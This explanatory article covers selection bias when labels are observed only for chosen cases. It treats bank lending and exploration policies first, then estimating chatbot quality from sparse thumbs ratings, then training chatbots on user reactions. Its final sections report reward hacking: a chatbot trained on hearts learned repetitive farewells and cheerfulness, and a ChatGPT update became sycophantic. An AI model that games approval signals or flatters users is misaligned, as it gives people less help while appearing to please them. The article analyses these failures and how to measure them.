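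The proposed remedy keeps refused applicants in the training data. For each of them, the bank sets a range for the chance of repayment and trains the model to minimize an upper limit on its error over that range. For accepted applicants, it uses the real outcomes. If the bank knows nothing about the refused applicants in the counterexample, this moves θ to about 0.1 instead of B. That is much closer to the right model, but it still gives 90% of applicants a 47% chance of repaying, so the bank refuses them. If the bank knew that at least half of them would repay, θ would return to zero and everyone would get a loan.

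The paper narrows the ranges by assuming a limit on how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. For example, suppose this chance changes by at most 10 percentage points for every 50 points of credit score. If accepted applicants with a score of 650 repay 80% of the time, applicants with a score of 600 would repay between 70% and 90% of the time.

In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, the average range for refused applicants shrank to about 8 percentage points. The method ended closer to the stable model than any other method that lacked the missing outcomes. The paper proves that the method stays within a certain distance of that model, but not that it converges. The main experiments assume that the bank knows how quickly repayment can change. If the bank uses a fixed threshold, it can't learn this from accepted applicants alone, so a further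 experiment estimates it from a small group accepted at random.

### Fairness over many rounds

Retraining can also hide unfairness. *Equality of opportunity*, a common fairness standard, requires a lender to approve the same share of good borrowers in each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that if the lender calculates this share using only accepted applicants, it gets 100% for every group and concludes that there is no disparity.

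That paper proposes SELLF, an algorithm that predicts the missing outcomes and uses the predictions to estimate the disparity. The predictions are least reliable when refused applicants differ greatly from those accepted in earlier rounds. SELLF therefore penalises rules that separate the two groups too sharply, which makes it more likely to accept some doubtful applicants.

The researchers tested it on simulated borrowers whose credit scores rose after repayment and fell after default. Each method started with 1,000 units of money.

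| Method | Disparity | Average money held |
|---|---|---|
| Four methods that use only accepted applicants' outcomes | 0.30–0.41 | 1,625–1,630 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| A fairness method that can see every outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |

SELLF earned much less than the first four methods, but so did the method with access to every outcome. Most of the lost income therefore seems to result from equal treatment rather than missing data. In a simulation of school admissions, neither SELLF nor the method with full information met the fairness target.

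SELLF trained for 500,000 simulated steps. The researchers acknowledge that deploying a system to train it may not be feasible when decisions have serious consequences, and they suggest adapting the method to historical data.

### What one trial loan is worth

A lender can break the loop by *exploring*, which means approving some people its model would refuse, as Monedo did with its random approvals. It first needs to know whether the information is worth the expected losses.

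Suppose a repaid loan earns 0.4 units and a default loses 0.6, so lending is profitable only if the repayment rate exceeds 0.6. A new group of applicants has a repayment rate of either 0.9 or 0.1, and the lender considers both equally likely. The expected rate is 0.5, so a loan loses 0.1 on average. A system that considers only the return on the current loan will refuse the applicant. It then learns nothing about the group's repayment rate, so it refuses the next applicant for the same reason.

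Now suppose the lender makes one trial loan.

| Result of the trial | Chance | Expected repayment rate of the next applicant | Best decision | Expected profit on the next applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 50% | 0.82 | Approve | 0.22 |
| Default | 50% | 0.18 | Refuse | 0 |

The trial costs 0.1 in expectation and raises the expected profit on the next applicant by 0.11, which more than covers the cost. It raises the expected profit on each later applicant by at least as much.

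This works because the lender is very unsure about the group. If the two possible rates were 0.55 and 0.45, the expected rate would still be 0.5, but no trial could pay because neither rate is high enough to justify lending. The lender also needs more applicants from the same group after it learns the result, and if the loan lasts five years, it may wait a long time for that result.

After one default, there is still a 10% chance that the group's rate is 0.9. A second trial would lose 0.42 on average, but knowing the true rate would be worth 0.03 for each later applicant. The lender should therefore stop if it expects no more than 14 further applicants, but try again if it expects several hundred.

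### When to stop trying

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, worked out the best policy for a lender that discounts future profits. He first studied applicants who all look alike, and set out the calculation in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020). Let n be the number of outcomes so far, p the share that were successes, c the break-even rate, and γ the weight on the next applicant relative to the current one. The value of the best policy is

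V(n, p) = max{ p − c + γ[ pV(n + 1, p₊) + (1 − p)V(n + 1, p₋) ], 0 },

where p₊ and p₋ are the updated shares after another success or failure. The first part, p − c, is the expected profit on the current applicant. The part in square brackets is the value of continuing with one more outcome. The lender approves the applicant if the sum is above zero.

The threshold for approval starts below c and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. With c = 0.6 and γ = 0.95, for example, the lender should approve the next applicant after 1 success in 2 outcomes, but not after 50 in 100. The success rate is 50% in both cases, but after 100 outcomes the true rate is very unlikely to be above 60%.

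This policy is deterministic, and once it refuses a group it never tries that group again. An unlucky group can therefore be shut out permanently, even though the policy is the best one for the lender. Wei shows that this result depends on discounting. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, it should always give every group some chance of approval, because a few more losses don't change that average, while wrongly refusing a profitable group forever lowers it.

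When applicants differ in a limited number of recorded ways, it is best to run a separate policy for each type. When the features are more complicated, Wei uses a model's prediction in place of p, and measures confidence by retraining the model on resampled data and checking how much its predictions vary.

### Approving some people by lottery

Kilbertus and colleagues instead use policies that always give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The lender then has overlap and knows the exact propensities, so it can rely on inverse-propensity weighting, provided nobody overrides the randomized decisions.

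Their *semi-logistic* policy approves every loan applicant whose score s is at least zero. It approves the others with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which is nearly 50% just below the threshold, 27% at s = −1 and 5% at s = −3.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested their policies on data about people who had been through the criminal justice system in Broward County, Florida. They simulated release decisions and showed the algorithms whether people were rearrested only if they had been released. A fixed threshold did slightly better at first, but after 100 of the 200 rounds the policies with a lottery had higher total benefits, even with their early mistakes counted. The researchers warn that the dataset itself probably has selective labels.

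Wei objects that their method doesn't account for the cost of exploration when it chooses a policy. His own policy does, but it gives up the guarantee that nobody is excluded forever.

### Who pays for the trial

The trial loan's expected cost of 0.1 includes only the lender's money. In the lending model in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), default lowers a borrower's credit score and refusal leaves it unchanged, so someone who defaults on a trial loan can end up worse off than if the lender had refused. If we value that harm at 0.3 units per default, the expected cost rises to 0.25, and it takes about three later applicants to recover it.

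*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on how such borrowers fare. The researchers worked with a Nigerian phone lender that approved randomly chosen applicants regardless of their credit scores. About three months later, automatic approval had raised subjective well-being by 0.281 standard deviations. The researchers ruled out large effects, good or bad, on income, spending and resilience.

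But 23% of borrowers in the sample defaulted at least once, which barred them from further loans, and the average effect could hide harm to them. The first loans also averaged only about $15, so we can learn little from the results about a bakery that defaults on $20,000.

Exploration is harder to defend when the decision is whether to release someone from jail. Kilbertus and colleagues describe release by coin flip as unacceptable or unethical. The defendant may be glad to take part, but if they commit a crime, much of the harm falls on a victim who never agreed to the experiment. A court could instead randomise the advice that judges see, as Dane County did, but this produces no outcomes for people whom judges would jail whatever the advice.

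*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) observes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, typically accepts random exploration early on in exchange for later rewards. Adding up those rewards ignores that the people who bear the early losses may not share in the later gains. But a lender that never explores also harms the good borrowers it will always refuse.

### Smaller trials and outside data

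A lender can reduce the cost by experimenting only near its threshold. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) proposes setting a lower limit on scores and approving applicants between that limit and the threshold with some probability. For instance, a bank that normally requires a score of 650 might approve 10% of applicants between 600 and 650, and nobody below 600. It would then adjust the limit and the probability as it learns.

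They prove that this can correct the bank's estimates if scores have a single-peaked distribution, and in their experiments it cost less than exploring without a lower limit. But the bank still has no outcomes below 600, so its estimates there depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. If the bank is wrong about a group that scores far below the threshold, experiments near the threshold may never include that group.

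The bank could also make the trials smaller. Yang and colleagues suggest a microloan before a major loan, or a short contract before a permanent job. Smaller trials give weaker evidence, because someone who repays $500 may still default on $20,000. In their analysis, smaller trials correct the data more slowly but can cost less. The Nigerian lender already does something similar, gradually offering larger loans to customers who repay.

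Another option is to buy data on whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* notes that the retraining loop disappears if new outcomes enter the data regardless of the decision. Bought data would only partly do this, because other lenders also chose those borrowers and may have offered them different terms. The bank would need actual repayment histories, because a credit bureau's score is just another prediction. Applicants whom every lender refuses would still have no outcomes.

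## Estimating an assistant's quality from the few users who rate it

A company that runs a chatbot has a more extreme version of the lender's problem. Most answers never get a rating, and users decide which ones do. *Approval*, the share of ratings that are thumbs-up, can therefore differ greatly from the share of answers that satisfied people.

### From answer to click

Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that adds up overdue invoices. Several things must happen before the company's log contains a rating of the answer.

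First, a user has to be using the product to rate it, and people who disliked it may already have left. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Those who wrote more negative messages over four weeks were somewhat less likely to use the assistant in the next four, though the correlation was only 0.15. If 20% of a product's users are unhappy and half of them leave, the share of satisfied users rises from 80% to 89% even though the answers haven't improved.

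If the office worker dislikes the first answer and asks for another, she might give the second one a thumbs-up and leave the first unrated. To rate an answer, she has to read it and click, which Nam and colleagues think most developers won't interrupt their work to do.

A rating she gives before trying the formula also reflects only how plausible it looks. If she tries it first and it works, she may never come back to the chat to rate it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, because satisfied users often end the conversation.

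### Published rating rates

The Google developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 answers, or 0.6%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives a range of 0.5% to 5% for chatbots in commercial use.

The share of positive ratings depends heavily on how users give feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 563,612 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The monthly totals are almost identical, which suggests that the researchers sampled a fixed number each month, so the totals can't be used to estimate how often users rate.

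Written reactions, by contrast, are more often negative than positive. When Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of the developers' messages, it labelled about 7% negative and 1% positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that positive feedback was rare in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Dissatisfied users often have to write again to get a better answer, which satisfied users don't need to do.

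Nam and colleagues got a signal for 13 times as many answers from users' tone as from thumbs ratings, but the people who write "this doesn't work" are still a selected group. The tone classifier also misses some of these signals. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with only 75% of its "neutral" labels.

### The odds rule

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 8,000 satisfy the user and 2,000 don't. Users who rate an answer always click thumbs-up if it satisfied them and thumbs-down if it didn't.

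| Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| 2% | 2% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 240 | 10 | 96% |

The answers are equally good in every row, but approval reflects their quality accurately only in the second row, where both kinds of user are equally likely to rate.

To correct the other two rows, let q be the share of answers that satisfy users, r₊ the rate at which satisfied users rate, and r₋ the rate for dissatisfied users. For every answer the chatbot gives, there are qr₊ thumbs-up and (1 − q)r₋ thumbs-down on average. The observed odds, thumbs-up divided by thumbs-down, are therefore

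qr₊ / [(1 − q)r₋].

Multiplying by r₋/r₊ leaves the true odds of satisfaction:

q / (1 − q) = observed odds × (r₋ / r₊).

In the first row, the observed odds are 80/120, or 0.67, and dissatisfied users are six times as likely to rate as satisfied users. The true odds are 0.67 × 6 = 4, so 80% of answers satisfied users. In the last row, the observed odds are 24 and dissatisfied users are one sixth as likely to rate, so the true odds are again 4.

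By the same rule, approval can change even if the assistant's quality does not. Approval of Claude rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Better answers could explain the rise, but so could a fall of about 40% in dissatisfied users' likelihood of rating relative to that of satisfied users. Sharma and colleagues warn that trends in their data may reflect changes in who gives feedback. The subjects of the rated conversations also changed over the period, with the share about software development falling.

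### Why the ratings can't reveal the ratio

The company knows how many answers it gave and how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down it received. The rule needs r₋/r₊, but many different values fit the same ratings. All of these situations produce 80 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down from 10,000 answers:

| Share of answers that satisfy | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
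| 10% | 8% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 80% | 1% | 6% |
| 96% | 0.8% | 30% |

As with the loan records, more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Worst-case bounds are also of little use, because the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 0.8%, if none of the silent users were satisfied, to 98.8%, if all of them were.

Dividing the answers by topic helps only if the company assumes something about how rating habits vary between topics. Suppose 10,000 answers about spreadsheets receive 90 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, and 10,000 answers about tax receive 60 and 240. If r₊ and r₋ are the same for both topics, the number of satisfied users in each topic is its thumbs-up divided by r₊, and the number of dissatisfied users is its thumbs-down divided by r₋. These must add up to 10,000:

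90/r₊ + 60/r₋ = 10,000

60/r₊ + 240/r₋ = 10,000.

The solution is r₊ = 1% and r₋ = 6%, so 90% of the spreadsheet answers and 60% of the tax answers satisfied users.

Now suppose those percentages are right, but dissatisfied tax users rate only 3% of the time. The tax answers then receive 120 thumbs-down instead of 240, and the same calculation gives 75% for spreadsheets and 50% for tax. Both estimates are too low, and the company could not tell this from its ratings.

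### A hierarchical Bayesian correction

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, let rating habits differ between topics and use outside information to fill the gap. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert each user's prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group similar prompts into topics.
2. For each topic, count the answers, the ratings and the thumbs-up.
3. Fit a model in which each topic has its own share of good answers, its own r₊ and its own ratio r₋/r₊. The model is *hierarchical*, which means that estimates for topics with few ratings move towards the average for all topics.
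4. Average the topics' estimated quality, weighting each by its share of all answers instead of its share of ratings.

Step 3 adds the outside information as priors on the rating rates. Under the first prior, satisfied users probably rate between about 4% and 11% of the time, with 7% in the middle. Under the second, dissatisfied users are probably 1.4 to 4.6 times as likely to rate, with 2.5 in the middle. The model has no strong prior about quality itself, but by the odds rule, information about this ratio is also information about quality.

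Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They counted answers that scored 7 or more as good, which was 62.5% of them. The grouping step assigned about half of the 20,000 sampled answers to 18 topics, and they discarded the rest.

The researchers simulated the ratings instead of collecting them from users. They gave each topic a random r₊ between 2% and 12% and a random ratio between 1 and a maximum that they varied.

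| Largest possible ratio | Error of raw approval | Error after weighting topics | Error of the Bayesian correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18.0 points | 11.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 36.3 points | 24.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 43.0 points | 31.2 points | 12.9 points |

The paper's abstract says that raw approval was off by 25 to 43 points and the corrected estimate by 4 to 13, but the 25 should be 2.5. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the correction made the estimate worse, because its priors assumed that the two groups rated at different rates.

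The middle column uses inverse-propensity weights based on each topic's overall rating rate. These weights can't correct for angrier users being more likely to rate than other users in the same topic.

The full method's estimate depended mostly on its priors. With a largest ratio of 10, it estimated that 54.8% of answers were good. The same model with weak priors gave 30.0%, which was too low. A version that assumed the same r₊ and r₋ for every topic, as in the spreadsheet and tax example, gave 84.7%, which was too high. A simpler version that ignored the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users was wrong by 26 points, yet it fitted the ratings almost as well as the full method. A company therefore can't choose between these models by checking which one best predicts its ratings.

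Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times, and the method's 95% interval contained the true figure every time, but the intervals were typically 40 percentage points wide. In the main test, the interval ran from 38% to 72%, which was too wide to show whether most answers were good.

The test was also easier than real use would be, because the prior for r₊ was centred on 7%, the exact average in the simulation. For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the company's dashboard, assuming that about half of all answers are good. The ratio r₋/r₊ is then roughly thumbs-down divided by thumbs-up. But the odds rule multiplies this ratio by thumbs-up divided by thumbs-down, so the estimated odds are always 1, or 50% satisfied. In the chatbot example, the company would get 50% from both the first row and the last, although the true figure in each is 80%.

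They argue that this isn't circular, because the priors are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess. A wide prior makes the interval better reflect the uncertainty, but it does little to move the estimate away from 50%. The simulation wouldn't have shown this clearly, since the true figure of 62.5% was fairly close to 50%.

The evidence from a real product is even weaker. The paper cites a deployed system with 34% approval and a "recovered true quality" of 83%. Both figures come from an earlier publication co-written by Morandi. Its core method was the simpler version, which was off by 26 points in the simulation. If the 83% came from that method, it isn't an independent measurement.

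### Choosing whom to ask

The company can avoid much of this by choosing which answers people rate. Suppose it picks 500 of the 10,000 answers at random and asks each user whether the answer was satisfactory. If everyone replies, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, and the estimate is much better than one based on 200 ratings from volunteers.

The error from nonresponse is limited if most people reply. Suppose a company surveys 500 users, of whom 400 are satisfied, and 60% of the satisfied users and 75% of the dissatisfied ones reply. The company hears from 240 satisfied users and 75 dissatisfied ones, so it measures 76% satisfaction instead of 80%. Even with no assumption about the 185 people who didn't reply, satisfaction among the 500 must be between 48% and 85%.

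The company can follow up some of the people who didn't reply, perhaps with a phone call or a small payment. If it reaches a random fifth of the 185, it will typically find 32 satisfied users and 5 dissatisfied ones. Each of them represents five people, so the company adds 160 and 25 to its totals and gets 400 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied, or 80% satisfied. This works only if nearly everyone in the follow-up replies. Contacting a fifth of the 185 is much cheaper than contacting all of them, and easier than contacting the 9,800 people who ignored the thumbs.

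A survey also lets the company work out how likely dissatisfied users are to rate compared with satisfied ones. If the survey shows that 80% of users are satisfied but only 40% of ratings are positive, dissatisfied users are six times as likely to rate. The company can use that ratio to correct its ordinary ratings between surveys, but it will need a new survey if the chatbot, its users or the rating buttons change.

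Another option is to have a judge other than the user assess a random sample of conversations. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied about 100,000 randomly chosen US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. They kept these separate from another 100,000 that had thumbs ratings, because they expected strong selection bias in the ratings. A language model judged whether Copilot had completed the user's task in each conversation.

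Across types of work, completion rates correlated with approval at above 0.75, which Tomlinson and colleagues treat as support for the language model's judgements. The correlation is weaker evidence that the overall level of either measure is accurate. If dissatisfied users were six times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating, whatever the task, approval would still rank the tasks correctly but would be far too low for all of them. The model also makes mistakes. In a separate check on other conversations, its agreement with people was only modestly better than chance, as was people's agreement with each other.

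*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch, annotators compared two versions side by side, chatting with both at once and picking the better reply at each turn. The software then continued the conversation with one of the two replies at random, so that the history wouldn't favour either version.

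Annotators judge every pair, so which replies get rated doesn't depend on who volunteers. Meta's model won 37.4% of comparisons against OpenAI's GPT-4o in its third version and 46.2% in its seventh. But a win rate doesn't measure how many replies are good enough, because a reply can win when both are bad. The annotators may also prefer different replies than the product's users do. If a company instead shows the two answers to its own users, they can skip the question, so the ratings again come only from people who choose to give them.

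### When an A/B test cancels the selection

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of its product, much as the Dane County trial randomly assigned hearings. The comparison is fair if the company measures the result for everyone in both groups.

Approval ratings cover only the answers that users chose to rate, so random assignment alone doesn't ensure a fair comparison. Suppose a company tests two possible replacements for its chatbot and collects 10,000 answers from each.

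| Version | Satisfied | Rating rates (satisfied, dissatisfied) | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 1%, 6% | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| More accurate | 85% | 1%, 6% | 85 | 90 | 49% |
| Friendlier but less accurate | 75% | 2%, 6% | 150 | 150 | 50% |

The more accurate version doesn't change who rates, so the unknown ratio r₋/r₊ is the same as for the current version and cancels when the company divides one version's odds by the other's. The odds of a thumbs-up and the true odds of satisfaction both rise by a factor of 1.42. The company correctly learns that this version is better, but the ratings show a gain of nine percentage points when the true gain is five.

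The friendlier version makes satisfied users twice as likely to click. It satisfies fewer people than the current version, but it has the highest approval of the three.

The same problem can affect measures that don't involve ratings. After launch, Meta typically gave each version to 10% of users for a week and measured engagement in two ways. "Breadth" averages how regularly everyone in the group chatted. "Depth" averages how much people engaged, but only among those who engaged at all, and a new version can change which people engage.

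Suppose the old and new versions of an assistant each have 1,000 users. With the old version, 400 people send 24 messages each, 100 send 4 each, and 500 send none, so those who chat send an average of 20. If the new version drives away the 100 light users and changes nothing else, that average rises by 20%, to 24, even though the total number of messages falls by 4%. Dividing the total by all 1,000 users would have shown the fall.

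This probably doesn't explain Meta's best results. In one test, for example, depth rose by 18.2% and breadth by 4.47%. Nie and colleagues were right to report both measures, because a rise in depth alone would have been ambiguous.

To compare satisfaction, a company can survey a random sample from each group and follow up with people who don't reply. The comparison still leaves out anyone who stopped using the product before the test began. It also misses harm that appears after the test ends or that users don't notice. This limit mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI relied partly on A/B results in deciding to release a ChatGPT update.

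## Training an assistant on approval signals

OpenAI had also trained that update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company withdrew the update within days because ChatGPT had become too eager to please. Biased ratings do more damage in training than in measurement, because training pushes the assistant towards whatever gets good ratings.

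### From a heart to a training signal

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on an answer and add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a chatbot on these hearts. The method has three steps:

1. Label each logged answer 1 if the user gave it a heart and 0 otherwise.
2. Train a *reward model* to predict this label from the conversation so far and the answer. Its score is the estimated chance of a heart.
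3. Have the chatbot write several answers to the same prompt, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that it becomes more likely to write the highest-scoring one. Repeat this with many prompts, with a penalty that stops the chatbot from drifting too far from the original.

In step 3, the reward model predicts how users would have reacted, so users take no part. This makes training fast, but the chatbot learns from the reward model's mistakes as well as from users' opinions.

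If only satisfied users give hearts, the reward model is estimating

P(heart) = P(satisfied) × P(heart, if satisfied).

Training can raise the share of users who give an answer a heart either by satisfying more users or by getting more of the satisfied ones to give a heart. Suppose users ask for help with a tax form. A plain, complete answer would satisfy 90% of them, and 1% of the satisfied ones would give it a heart. A vaguer answer that ends with warm good wishes would satisfy 70%, but 2% of those would give it a heart. The vaguer answer would get hearts from 1.4% of users and the complete one from 0.9%, so training favours the vaguer answer.

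### Three gaps in the log

Users give hearts to about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. If 80% of its answers are satisfactory, then among every 1,000 answers, about 799 good ones and 200 bad ones get no heart and are labeled 0. If every satisfied user were equally likely to give a heart, the missing hearts would slow learning but wouldn't change which answers the reward model ranks highest, because the better of two answers would still get more hearts.

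The ranking goes wrong because users react to some kinds of answers more than others. They often copy a factual answer into a document but rarely copy a reply from a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave lower scores to valid refusals as a result. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped.

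The log also contains reactions only to the answer that the user saw, so nobody knows whether the user would have preferred another. And a heart may be a response to the whole conversation, not just that answer. Han and colleagues tested how much the missing comparison matters, using a public dataset in which annotators had chosen the better of two answers. They kept one randomly chosen answer from each pair, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on these single answers. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a model trained on the full pairs. This suggests that a company can learn from separate conversations if it has a judgement on each one, but a chatbot's log has judgements on very few.

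### Why weights on whole answers are unstable

Engineers might try to deal with the unseen answers by inverse-propensity weighting. They have an advantage over the bank here, because the software can calculate exactly how likely the old chatbot was to write each logged answer. To estimate how many hearts a new chatbot would get, they could weight each logged answer by

w = (probability that the new chatbot writes it) / (probability that the old chatbot wrote it).

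A chatbot writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the weight w is the product of the tokens' ratios. If the new chatbot is 2% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 200-token answer, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If it is 2% less likely to choose each token, the weight is about 0.018. The first answer then counts almost 3,000 times as much as the second, although the two chatbots hardly differ on any single token.

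Small differences mostly cancel out if they go in both directions at random, so they are harmless, but larger random differences are not. The table shows how many equally weighted answers would be as informative as a million logged 200-token answers, if each token's ratio is equally likely to be above or below 1 by the amount shown.

| Difference at each token | Equivalent number of answers |
|---|---|
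| 2% | 920,000 |
| 10% | 137,000 |
| 20% | 390 |

If 0.1% of answers receive hearts, 390 answers would usually include none with a heart. Weighting answers in this way also does not correct for which users choose to react.

A reward model avoids these weights by filling in the missing reactions. This is a form of imputation and carries the same risk of unnoticed extrapolation. Later stages of training still use ratios of probabilities, but these compare the chatbot with a very recent version of itself. In the formula that Nie and colleagues use for Meta's AI characters, the chatbot gets no further credit for an answer once its ratio has moved beyond a set limit. They also found that a version trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth in an A/B test than one trained on prompts from older models' conversations.

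### Separating satisfaction from the habit of reacting

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM to address the first two gaps. Its main example is a user who may copy an answer. A user is *active* if they would copy a satisfactory answer and *passive* if they wouldn't. Each pair of a user and an answer belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the user is active or passive and whether the answer is satisfactory.

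| Group | Satisfied? | Active? | Copy in the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

A copy identifies its group with certainty, but an answer without a copy could belong to any of the other three. ImplicitRM trains two models side by side. One estimates a, the chance that an answer satisfies the user, and the other estimates b, the chance that the user is active. If there is no copy, the chance that the user was satisfied anyway is

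a(1 − b) / (1 − ab).

Suppose a user has a 60% chance of being satisfied with either a factual answer or a reply in a casual chat. A satisfied user copies the factual answer 50% of the time and the chat reply 5% of the time, and a dissatisfied user never copies either. If the user doesn't copy the text, the chance that they were satisfied falls to 43% for the factual answer and 59% for the chat reply. The absence of a copy is therefore much stronger evidence of dissatisfaction with the factual answer than with the chat reply.

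Let p be this updated chance, with p = 1 for any answer that the user copied. ImplicitRM trains the satisfaction model to minimise the average of

−p ln(a) − (1 − p) ln(1 − a),

so the uncopied factual answer counts as 43% of a good example and 57% of a bad one. It trains the other model in the same way on the chance that the user was active, recalculates the groups and repeats.

Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the estimated group probabilities are correct. But calculating those probabilities requires a and b, and the log determines only their product, ab. If users copy 6% of answers of some kind, perhaps 60% of users are satisfied and 10% of those copy, or perhaps 10% are satisfied and 60% of those copy. Both fit the log perfectly, as does every other pair with the same product. The formulas are also symmetric in a and b, so swapping satisfaction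 and activity throughout would fit the copies equally well. As with the odds rule for thumbs ratings, the company needs outside information, such as a survey, to choose between these explanations.

The method also assumes that users copy only answers that satisfy them, which fails if somebody copies a bad answer to complain about it. It further assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same answer are equally likely to be active. This matters less, because dissatisfied users never copy in this model, so only satisfied users' habits affect the log.

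Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets, hiding some of the known labels to imitate missing reactions. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions account for. "Best rival" is whichever of 14 other correction methods did best on each dataset.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
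| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best rival | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as dislike, a change that several older methods also make. ImplicitRM outperforms the best alternative by 0.03 to 0.05, but one alternative had a smaller average error on two of the three datasets.

The simulated users were also easier to learn from than real ones. Wang and colleagues say they hid reactions to good answers at random, so every good answer had the same chance of a visible reaction. The simulation therefore leaves out the difference in reaction rates between factual answers and casual chat that motivates the method. The lowest chance they tried was 10%, far above the rate at which Meta's users give hearts.

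They then used the reward models to train two chatbots and measured how often the chatbots responded safely to harmful requests. On one benchmark, one of the chatbots responded safely 84% of the time when the reward model treated silence as dislike and 93% of the time with ImplicitRM. The labels behind these reward models were ratings of how harmful an answer was, so this result doesn't show that learning from real copy clicks would make a chatbot safer.

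### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million answers with real reactions, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which ones had hearts. They acknowledge that a heart is only a proxy for satisfaction, but they didn't try to separate satisfaction from the habit of reacting.

They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. Users who gave hearts to a share of answers ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. These figures compare different people, and someone who already likes the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often, so they don't show that getting more hearts from the same person would bring that person back.

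The reward model had an AUROC of 0.85 on new conversations, but a model could do well on this test just by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts. A better test used ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained directly on hearts. The reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests.

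Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the hearts had in training. All three also learned from separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
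| Change in hearts from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increases are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. In a million answers, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts and the aggressive version about 1,280. The 95% interval for the moderate version's increase runs from less than 1% to about 19%.

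The aggressive version learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often give one as they end a pleasant chat. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version wished them a wonderful day and said goodbye, then did so again in reply to the next message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

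The farewells can't explain most of the extra hearts, though. If messages with "bye" still got twice the average number of hearts, increasing their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the total by only about 2%. Han and colleagues found that the chatbot had become more cheerful overall, and that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may have enjoyed those conversations more. Others may have been equally satisfied but more likely to give a heart to a warm message, as with the friendlier chatbot in the earlier A/B example. The test measured only hearts, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

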